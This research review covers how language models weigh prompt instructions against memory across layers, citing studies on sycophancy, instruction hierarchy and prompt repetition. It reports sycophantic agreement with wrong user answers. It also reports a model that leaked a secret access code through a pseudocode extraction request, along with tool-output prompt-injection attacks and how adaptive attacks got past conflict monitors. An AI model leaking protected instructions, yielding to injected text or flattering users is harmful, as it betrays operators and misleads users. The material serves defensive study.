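In *Competition of Mechanisms*, an early study of this competition, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and the larger Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 ranked the prompt's answer ("Google") above "Apple" 96% of the time. Under the logit lens, this advantage appeared after the fifth layer and then grew.

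Two attention heads in the last two layers accounted for almost 70% of the opposition to "Google", the answer given in the statement. They attended to that word and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple", the memorised answer. Multiplying this attention by five raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to 50%. A late signal could therefore override the statement even though the model had read it in time.

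These prompts are easy to complete by copying, because the second sentence repeats the first. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but found that the prompt's answer scored markedly lower when they asked a question instead ("What company developed iPhone?"). In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. They also found that GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts, so in many cases there was no clearly memorised answer for the prompt to compete with. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads favouring the text can switch to favouring memory after a slight change in the conflict.

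Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied more realistic failures. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of data, in which people had marked the statements that the retrieved text didn't support. They gave each answer from Llama-2-7B-chat two kinds of score:

- The context score takes the 10% of retrieved tokens to which an attention head attends most, and measures how similar their top-layer states are to the state of the word being generated.
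- The memory score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the word probabilities under the logit lens.

If $q$ stands for those probabilities, the memory score at layer $\ell$ is

$$P_\ell = \text{JSD}\left(q(h^{\text{mid},\ell}) \,\|\, q(h^{\ell})\right)$$

Here $h^{\text{mid},\ell}$ is the state just before the feed-forward block, $h^{\ell}$ is the state just after it, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 when two sets of probabilities match.

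In unfaithful answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores, and late feed-forward blocks had higher memory scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that models usually attend to the right text but lose the information while generating the answer, as late feed-forward blocks add too much from memory.

The scores support this less directly than their names suggest. An answer that departs from the text will tend to have states less similar to the text's, whatever caused the departure. The memory score also counts changes that a feed-forward block can make to the probabilities by processing what attention has just brought from the document. Attention to a caveat doesn't show that the caveat's tokens already held the right conclusion. Information that seems to have been lost may not yet have been computed at the layer where attention read those tokens.

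The interventions are better evidence. Sun and colleagues disturbed the heads that copy from the text and amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Both changes affected the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to other components did. They then strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late blocks whenever an answer looked unfaithful, and GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. Like V-Steer, this method changes each signal's strength but not its layer, so the improvement supports competition between signals over lateness as the explanation.

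### A picture recognised too late

The closest thing to a timing test comes from models that accept images. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven of them false statements, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower's location. The question either named the tower or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact when nothing contradicted it. These are some of the rates at which models gave the memorised answer:

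| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Country of a building | 35% | 56% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 26% | 75% |

The gap was small or absent for some kinds of question, such as people's birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost none anywhere.

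Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference to the layers that recall facts. When a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, early and middle feed-forward blocks normally add facts about it to the hidden states of its name's tokens. To see how the false statement interferes, the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to it in every layer up to a chosen cutoff. The models shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. Early attention to the statement therefore seems to work by stopping those blocks from recalling the true location.

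Blocking the same attention changed little when the tower was shown in a picture. The models apparently needed more layers to recognise it, and by then the feed-forward blocks that recall its location had already run.

The researchers tested this with back-patching, inserting the picture's states from the upper half of the layers into the first layer. Memorised answers fell to nearly the rate for named subjects. The inserted states came from a run without the false statement, so they could supply the identity of the tower but nothing about Tokyo. Without back-patching, the model had linked the statement to the thing in the picture too late.

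A caveat could fail the same way. The leaflet's words are available from the first layer, but the model may recognise "XR" as the slow-release version only after it has recalled the general rule about crushing.

Extra processing may account for some of the effect, as in the earlier back-patching experiments. The early layers may also be unable to recall facts from states in a deep layer's format, which would reduce memorised answers even if the false statement had no more influence than before. If so, the same patch should also impair recall when nothing contradicts the fact.

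Written reasoning didn't remove the gap between names and pictures either. It lowered Ministral-3-8B's rate of memorised answers by about 29 percentage points for both, leaving them about 31 points apart. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the gap was still 27 points. If late recognition were the only problem, writing "this is the Eiffel Tower" should help, because later tokens could then read the name from their first layer. Perhaps the models didn't write the name before settling on an answer, or perhaps they would have relied on memory even if they had.

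*Too Late to Recall* (2025) attributes a different failure to the same delay. Of 14 models that accept images, 11 recalled facts about pictured subjects less well than their underlying language models recalled them from text. In the cases the paper examined closely, the weaker models recognised the subject too late to use their usual recall layers. In Paraselli and colleagues' study, late recognition instead protects memory from contradiction. The two results are compatible if, in the cases Paraselli and colleagues kept, recognition came early enough for recall but too late for the false statement to prevent it.

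### A user's opinion that displaces a correct answer

Text in a prompt can also have too much influence. Models often adopt a user's mistaken opinion, a tendency called sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion displaced a correct answer.

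To find where the opinion takes effect, the researchers applied the logit lens at each layer and scaled the result for option $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

If the logits of the four options are 2, 3, 4 and 6, the option with logit 4 scores (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. The top option always scores 1, even if its logit leads by only 0.01, so the measure can make a weak preference look strong.

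In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores with and without the user's opinion were similar through layer 10 and separated around layers 16 to 19, after which the user's answer scored higher. With the opinion present, the model never strongly preferred the correct answer, so the opinion seems to have prevented that preference from forming.

Wang and colleagues then swapped states between runs with and without the opinion, at layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Inserting the state from the run without the opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But these layers are at or next to the top of each model, where a swap can change even a settled answer, as in Agarwal's experiments, so the result doesn't show at which layer the opinion arrived.

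A later study places the arrival of the user's opinion much earlier. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In the run with the opinion, they replaced the last token's state, one layer at a time, with its state from the run without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12, although the logit lens showed no clear preference until after layer 16.

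The control prompts contained no opinion, and their correct answer had a different letter. The same kind of swap with these prompts had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model seems to retrieve its answer. The opinion therefore reached the last token about five layers before the answer did. The logit lens had not shown the opinion because it wasn't yet in the form of an answer.

A small set of attention heads below layer 17 carried the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely affected its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. But the effect of "Are you sure?", which suggests no particular answer, depended on partly different heads that appeared to suppress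 the original answer. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) found the effect at a similar depth when other AI agents supplied the wrong answers. Swaps restored the correct answer increasingly well between layers 14 and 18.

These results change what we can conclude about timing from the first study. An opinion whose effect becomes visible at layer 19 may have arrived at layer 12, early enough to redirect the search for an answer. An effect that appears in late layers is therefore weak evidence that a caveat arrived late, unless an intervention also shows when the caveat reached the question.

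### Users and documents influence answers in similar ways

A model may also use some of the same parts to process the user's opinion and a retrieved caveat. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four commercial models questions with an added claim about the answer and varied who made it. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

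Models that resisted users more also resisted good evidence more. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%, respectively. Half of these claims were correct and would have fixed an error, so Opus 5's caution left some errors uncorrected.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the weights responsible for sycophancy in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported it. This reduced sycophancy and barely changed general abilities, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Sycophancy and accepting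 reliable corrections therefore share some weights but not all.

Training the pharmacy's assistant to resist mistaken customers could also make it less responsive to the leaflet. The problem is how much weight the model gives each source, so moving the caveat to an earlier layer wouldn't solve it.

### Clinical hazards that a classifier can read but the answer misses

Some researchers argue that models hold safety information that their answers don't reflect. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an allergic reaction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recommended suitable action for 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, a model designed to work through named medical concepts, did so for 51 (35%).

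The researchers also trained a linear classifier on Qwen's internal states at each layer. The best one, at layer 23 of 28, separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between 98.2% and 45% as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

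They then tried four ways of correcting the answers from inside. The table shows the best result for each one's hazard-related intervention:

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the activity of medical concepts | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Amplify hazard-related features at layer 14 | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift the state towards successful cases at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
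| The same kind of shift at layer 23, with greater strength | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off randomly chosen concepts in Steerling corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 correct detections, so the targeted changes did no better than a random disturbance. The feature method changed no detections even with random features, which suggests the intervention was too weak to test anything. The two shifts helped only at high strength. At the lowest strength reported for both, they corrected as many cases as they broke.

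The 53-point figure overstates the gap. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks pairs of cases, while 45% is the share of hazards that the answers caught, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The researchers also scored answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's detection rate to 73%.

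The classifier may also have had an easy task. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and these contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. The rest were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of (132/144 + 188/256) / 2, or about 0.83. The AUROC was also 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of the signal may come from style and vocabulary, such as the names of two drugs, rather than from the model working out that the drugs interact.

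If the classifier detected the hazards themselves, information about them was present from the first layer and could hardly have been late. It would then have been outweighed, or the model would have failed to turn it into advice. If the classifier mostly detected wording, the conclusion that a patient needed urgent help could have been missing, late or outweighed. The classifier also averaged the states of all the input tokens, but the reply begins from the last one, so a hazard detectable in the average may not have reached the last token.

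The failed corrections don't settle whether an instruction can arrive too late to shape the answer. The successful shifts were in layers 22 and 23, which shows that late changes can still affect the reply, but nobody tried the same shift in earlier layers. Lateness is also a less likely explanation here than for a one-word answer, because the model could write up to 300 tokens and had a new chance to use the information at each one.

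### An experiment that would time a caveat

No published experiment appears to measure the layer at which a retrieved caveat changes an answer. Existing methods could measure this, starting with four versions of a medicine leaflet. Each says that people can generally crush the tablets, then gives an exception. Two versions describe a familiar medicine, and two describe an invented one that the model has memorised nothing about. For each medicine, one version states the exception directly ("Do not crush XR tablets") and the other states it indirectly ("This does not apply to the slow-release version").

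If memory outweighs the caveat, the model should make more errors with the familiar medicine than with the invented one, whichever wording is used. If the caveat arrives too late, the indirect wording should cause more errors even with the invented medicine, because the model needs extra layers to work out what "this" and "slow-release" refer to. But the model could also fail to reach the conclusion at all with the indirect wording, so error rates alone wouldn't show that the caveat was late.

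For each type of error, researchers could then compare two interventions. The first would use frozen back-patching to move the caveat's resolved state to a shallower layer. The second would double the strength of the caveat's effect in its original layers, as Yoon and colleagues did with "not". Moving the state should help more if the caveat was resolved too late, and doubling the effect should help more if the caveat was outweighed. As in the designs suggested earlier, the researchers would need a neutral control, such as a sentence about storing the tablets, and would need to choose the layers on one set of leaflets and test them on another.

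Researchers could also adapt the method that Paraselli and colleagues used for pictures, back-patching only the state of "XR" in the question, taken from a run without the leaflet. If that alone changed "yes" to "no", the model had processed the exception in time but had identified the user's tablet too late.

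## Giving the model a second pass over its instructions

Back-patching requires access to a model's internal states, which companies that build on a commercial model usually lack. They can still give the model a second pass over its instructions by letting it reason in writing, repeating the prompt, or having another run of the model check the answer. These methods often improve compliance, but that doesn't show that the instruction had come too late, because a second pass can also help when an instruction was missing or outweighed.

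### How a written conclusion gets back to the first layer

In the 40-layer pharmacy model, the conclusion that the rule covers tablets forms at layer 24, too late for the question's tokens to use. The token from which the model starts writing can still attend to that conclusion in the remaining layers. Those layers can turn it into words, which are available to later tokens from their first layer.

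The question's tokens don't change, but the answer now depends on tokens that come after the written conclusion. At these later tokens, the model still needs some layers to combine the conclusion's words into a statement, though probably fewer than it needed to work out the conclusion.

Writing also allows longer chains of computation. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before it answers, the longest chain in which each layer can build on the one before has

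$$L(T+1)$$

steps. With 40 layers and 100 written tokens, that is 4,040 steps instead of 40. But only what the model puts into words returns to the bottom, a limitation that recurrent designs try to remove.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that, without written steps, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. With $T$ written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can, provided their vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. In experiments, one layer was enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements took either many layers or written steps. According to *On the Expressive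 Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with unlimited written steps can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

These theorems show what some choice of weights could do, but training may not produce those weights. They also concern inputs of growing length, whereas applying a rule about doses takes only a few steps. They explain why writing can help when an instruction reaches the layers too late, but they don't establish how often a model runs short of layers when it applies a system prompt.

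Reasoning models often begin by restating the question. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found such restatements in 71–86% of the reasoning that three open models wrote for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they inserted a restatement into failed attempts, the scores of two reasoning models rose by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points, but a base model without reasoning training didn't improve. A second copy of the question therefore doesn't help every transformer, and models may have to learn how to use it.

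### Why a second copy of the prompt can help

An operator can also put the second copy in the prompt by writing the dosing rule, the question, and then both again. The second copy of the rule can attend to the first copy of the question, which the first copy of the rule can't do because it comes earlier. By layer 10, the tokens in the second copy of the rule may represent that "how much to take" falls under the rule. The second copy of the question can attend to this information from layer 11 onward, before its critical window opens.

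However, a second copy doesn't create a route from deep layers to shallow ones, so the longest chain of steps is still 40 layers. Repetition can help if access to the question lets the model reach the conclusion in fewer layers. If the conclusion still needs 24 sequential steps, it will form at layer 24 as before.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were asked not to reason. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never fell significantly. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

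The largest gains came from tasks that are hard to do in one reading. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 from 21% to 97%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose more when the options came before the question, which fits the proposed mechanism because the first copy of the options can't attend to the question. A system prompt has the same disadvantage because it comes before the user's message. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt did not help.

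When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt helped in 5 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, since written reasoning often starts by repeating the question.

Other studies found smaller gains or none. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question on three question-answering datasets and found no effect. If a passage comes before both copies of the question, the passage's tokens still can't attend to either copy.

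*PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that repeating the full prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. Full repetition also doubles the key-value cache and quadruples the attention computation while the model reads the prompt. Repeating only the 15% of tokens to which the model was predicted to assign the lowest probability gave an average of 68.3%, using about 59% as much cache as full repetition.

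The second copy doesn't always have to be in order. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gave models the same image twice and found that shuffling the pieces of the second copy worked as well as keeping them in place. The benefit came from processing the whole image again.

### Gains from text that says nothing

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, compared repetition with filler on 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. The models had to give a number immediately, without written reasoning. They saw each problem once, five times, or once followed by the numbers from 1 to 300:

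| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Problem once, plus filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |

The last three models gained nothing from either method. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68%.

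The extra tokens in filler seem to help by themselves, as they did on Greenblatt's two-step questions. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain, because Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% when Greenblatt told it that filler would follow but left the filler out, about the same as when the prompt didn't mention filler. If text with no content helps a model as much as another copy of the problem, the gain from repetition is weak evidence that information had reached the model's layers too late.

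Repetition can also make the task clearer. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested Opus 4.5 on sums such as an element's atomic number plus the age at which someone died. Without worked examples, the model got 64.7% right when it saw the question once and 84.7% when it saw it five times. Adding ten worked examples to the five copies raised this only to 85.7%. The extra copies provided much of the benefit that the examples would have, perhaps by making it clearer what kind of answer to give.

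### Repeating only the instruction

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, repeated an instruction but not the question. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions under eight headings, such as "Facts" and "Best alternative", and were not supposed to choose an answer before the third. A program checked whether each reply carried out all eight parts:

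| Position of the instruction | Replies that passed every check |
|---|---|
| System message | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 92.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% |
| System message and before the question | 91.5% |
| System message and after the question | 94.5% |
| Before and after the question | 93.5% |
| All three | 93.2% |

On average, a second copy raised the pass rate from 90.2% to 93.2%. The share of correct answers stayed at 60.2%, and the share of replies in which the model chose an answer too soon rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. In a blind comparison of 30 cases where the program detected an improvement, a reviewer saw no difference in 20.

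A single copy of the instructions placed after the question can attend to the question, but it worked less well than a single copy placed before it. Attending to the question may matter little here because the headings are the same for every question. It might help more with a dosing rule, which applies only to some questions.

A second copy can also strengthen an instruction by attracting more attention. Suppose the instruction's tokens have a combined attention weight of $w$ before the model scales all the weights to add up to 1, and the rest of the text has $r$. If both copies match the current token equally well, the instruction's share changes as follows:

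$$\frac{w}{w+r} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2w}{2w+r}$$

With $w = 1$ and $r = 9$, the share rises from 10% to 18%. This could help an instruction that was being outweighed. Repeating the whole prompt doesn't have this effect, because it doubles $r$ as well.

An experiment could separate these effects by adding either a copy of the rule or a statement of the conclusion, "This rule covers tablets," between the system prompt and the question. Both add emphasis to the rule, but only stating the conclusion removes the steps needed to reach it. If the model had been reaching the conclusion too late to use it, stating it should help much more than repeating the rule. Stating it would also help a model that had never reached the conclusion, so the researchers would first have to confirm that the conclusion appears in deep layers when neither sentence is added.

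### Failures after correct reasoning

If lateness were the main reason models ignore instructions, a model that had written down the right rule should usually follow it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tested reasoning models on conflicts between a system prompt and a later user message. The models were supposed to follow the system prompt. For each reply that didn't, another model read the written reasoning and identified the first step that went wrong:

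- **Instruction identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but decides wrongly which to follow.
- **Response realization:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply breaks it.

The pharmacy's model would fail at identification if it reasoned only about the headache. It would fail at conflict resolution if it mentioned the dosing rule but put the customer's request first. It would fail at response realization if it wrote "I must not name a dose" and then replied "400 mg".

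These categories describe what a model wrote, so they don't show what happened in its layers. An identification failure could occur because the rule was missing, arrived late or was outweighed. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of the computation, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence.

The researchers tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless turns, each a user message and a reply, between the system prompt and the conflicting message. At each conversation length, the tests included 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and required words, and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a secret.

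Longer conversations generally led to more violations, especially of the rules about format and wording. For these rules, Qwen mostly failed at conflict resolution when there were no inserted turns, but increasingly at identification as the conversation grew. Gemma also shifted towards identification failures, though it broke relatively few rules. In the safety conflicts, by contrast, Qwen mainly failed at conflict resolution, while Claude's failures rose modestly with length and were mostly in response realization.

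In one safety example, the system prompt contained the access code "noragrets" and an instruction never to include it in a reply. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning included this restriction, but its pseudocode contained the access code.

A shortage of layers can't easily explain this failure. The model had already written out the constraint, so it was available from the first layer at every token of the reply. The request to reproduce the instructions may have outweighed the constraint, or the model may not have connected "do not reveal the code" with the line of pseudocode it was writing. Mentioning the code in the reasoning may also have made it more likely to appear in the reply, as sometimes happens when a forbidden word is named.

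An instruction could still act too late in a narrower sense. When the code would come next, the model has to suppress that particular word, and in Rana's experiments on forbidden words, most of the suppression happened in the last two layers. But any delay would then be in suppressing the word, not in working out what the rule required.

In a follow-up study, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found many more realization failures, but often for a different reason. They gave models two text-processing tasks that operate on each other. For example, the system prompt has an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. Realization was the largest category of failure in eight of nine models, with shares from 69% to 98%. Many of these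 models hadn't ignored the instruction, but chose the right task and then made a mistake in carrying it out, such as processing the text incorrectly.

Training on 9,544 such conflicts also made models better at following the system prompt in other tasks. Chen and colleagues measured this by dividing each model's performance with a conflict by its performance without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. The models improved without reasoning in writing, so a fixed limit on depth can't explain many of the original failures. Yoon and colleagues' training on negation supports the same conclusion.

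### A rule the model can detect but doesn't follow

In a simpler test, Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system prompt that included "Only respond in English". The final user message asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one inserted turn and never with eight.

The researchers then added a message that asked either whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, or whether the model's reply had broken one. The model answered both questions with near-perfect accuracy, even in the long conversations.

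The system prompt's tokens come before all the inserted turns, so their states are the same whether one turn follows or eight. The fall to 0% therefore can't have happened because those tokens took more layers to process the rule. The change was in how later tokens found and used it. Picking the rule out from the extra text may have taken more layers, which would be a form of lateness, or the rule's share of attention may have shrunk as $r$ grew.

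Some evidence from smaller models supports the second explanation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a system prompt that told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French. At first, 31% of its 2,048-token replies stayed entirely in French. When the researchers increased later tokens' attention to the system prompt, 94% did. Like V-Steer, this strengthens the rule without moving it to an earlier layer. In a somewhat larger model, a similar boost also made replies more likely to drift into discussing the instruction itself.

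Near-perfect detection shows that Gemma had the information and ability to recognise the conflict, but not that it did so when it wrote the French reply. The added question comes after both the rule and the request and directs the model to compare them. Nothing prompted that comparison in the ordinary run, so the model may not have concluded that the request broke a rule.

### Checking the request while the answer is being written

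Kariyappa and Suh turned this detection ability into two monitors, each of which uses another run of the same model. The parallel input monitor works as follows:

1. The main run starts its answer as usual.
2. At the same time, a second run checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.
3. If it finds no conflict, the program uses the answer.
4. If it finds one, the program discards the answer, adds a warning about the conflict after the message, and starts the main run again.

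Discarding the answer is like a processor flush, except that the monitor can be wrong. The program also has to hold the answer back until the check finishes, because it can't withdraw words a user has already read.

After the model completes a draft, the sequential output monitor prompts it to check whether the draft breaks a higher-priority instruction. If so, the model rewrites the draft using a description of the problem. This monitor can catch a realization failure, which the parallel monitor can't detect because it receives only the input.

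The sequential monitor worked best on the rules about format and wording. It cut violations by 81–99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A general reminder to follow the system prompt, placed after the conflicting message, cut violations sharply, and the parallel monitor's more specific warning reduced them further. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, both monitors lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero.

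The monitors differed more in how well they noticed conflicts and how often they raised needless warnings:

| Model and type of conflict | Parallel: conflicts noticed | Parallel: needless warnings | Sequential: conflicts noticed | Sequential: needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, rules | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude, rules | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, rules | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
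| Gemma, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

The sequential monitor's figures measure how often it detected a conflict in the user's request, not how often it correctly rejected a draft. With Claude, the monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect.

On harmless requests to Gemma, the parallel monitor raised the median response time from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds, or 17%. The sequential monitor raised it to 69.4 seconds, or 48%. These times don't include restarts or rewrites, so requests that contain a conflict would take longer. Neither monitor noticeably reduced Gemma's success on ordinary tasks, which stayed at about 98%.

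The reductions were smaller when another model revised its attack after each failure, for up to eight attempts. The parallel monitor cut successful attacks by 56% for Gemma and 45% for GPT-5.3, compared with 49% and 30% for the sequential one. Claude improved less.

The two monitors also failed in different ways. Most attacks got past the sequential monitor because it accepted a draft that broke the rule. The parallel monitor detected nearly all the attacks that succeeded against it. The main run then restarted with a warning placed after the attack, and every token of the new answer could attend to that warning from the first layer. The model still broke the rule, so moving the conclusion to an earlier layer would probably not have been enough to stop these attacks.

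## Architectures that carry deep results back to shallow layers

When a model reasons in writing, its conclusions return to the first layer only as words. Some newer architectures return the internal state itself, so a conclusion from layer 24 could reach the shallow layers of later tokens without the model writing anything. The case for these designs doesn't rest only on late instructions, because Mozer and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer can also run out of layers when it has to track something that keeps changing.

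### A state that climbs the layers

Mozer and colleagues call the current situation a state, $s$. Each new piece of input $x_t$ updates it:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Suppose only the person holding a certain badge may ask the pharmacy's assistant about doses, and the conversation reports one badge swap after another among the staff. To work out who holds the badge after the fifth swap, the model needs the result of the fourth. If it computes the fourth result at layer 10, later tokens can use that result only from layer 11 onward, so the fifth result forms at layer 11 or deeper. Each swap requires at least one more layer, so a 40-layer model that works this way can follow at most 40 swaps.

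Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which Gemini 3 had to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. This is weak evidence that the model ran out of layers, because the game lasted only three turns and the earlier answers were still in the text. In a second game, a version that reasons in writing settled on 42 but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was already in the model's input, so it seems the model had the information in time but failed to use it.

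### Rereading instead of keeping track

Mozer and colleagues accept that transformers often don't need a running state, because they can look back over the whole text. In the 1990s, researchers tested whether recurrent networks could hold one piece of information across a long gap. This is trivial for a transformer, since it can attend to the place where the information first appeared.

Even a changing state may need few layers. The model can first combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. This takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ swaps, so 1,000 swaps need 10 layers instead of 1,000. Mozer and colleagues caution that results of this kind show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A transformer can also track some things separately, such as the locations of two people, which shortens each chain.

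The reply that models can reread their context is strong for a system prompt. A ban on naming doses doesn't change as the conversation continues, and the question's tokens can attend directly to its words. Connecting "how much to take" to the ban takes a few steps, however long the conversation is. Running out of layers is a more serious worry for permissions that depend on a series of earlier events, like the badge swaps. With a fixed rule, the narrower risk is that the conclusion forms at layer 24 when it has to be available to the question's tokens by layer 20.

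### Looping adds layers but no way down

A recurrent design feeds the result of a computation back into the same layers. Mozer and colleagues sort such designs by where the result goes and by how many tokens the model handles in each sequential step, meaning a step that training can't run for all tokens at once:

| The result returns to | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
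|---|---|---|---|
| The same tokens | Looped transformers | Recirculation | No example found |
| Later tokens | Block-recurrent transformers, which pass a memory between chunks of text | Mamba, which passes a compressed memory along within each layer | DeltaProduct, which updates such a memory several times per token |
| Both | Recurrent memory transformers | Feedback transformer, T²MLR, full-bandwidth transformer | Coconut, which processes its own hidden states for several rounds before the next token |

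Looped transformers are the most popular type. They run the same layers several times before producing a token, so $L$ layers run $K$ times give $KL$ steps. If we number these steps from 1 to $KL$, a token at step $m$ can still read earlier tokens only as they stood after step $m-1$, so the state climbs through the steps just as it climbed through the layers before. Looping a 40-layer model three times would raise the number of badge swaps it could follow one by one from 40 to 120, but it would not remove the limit.

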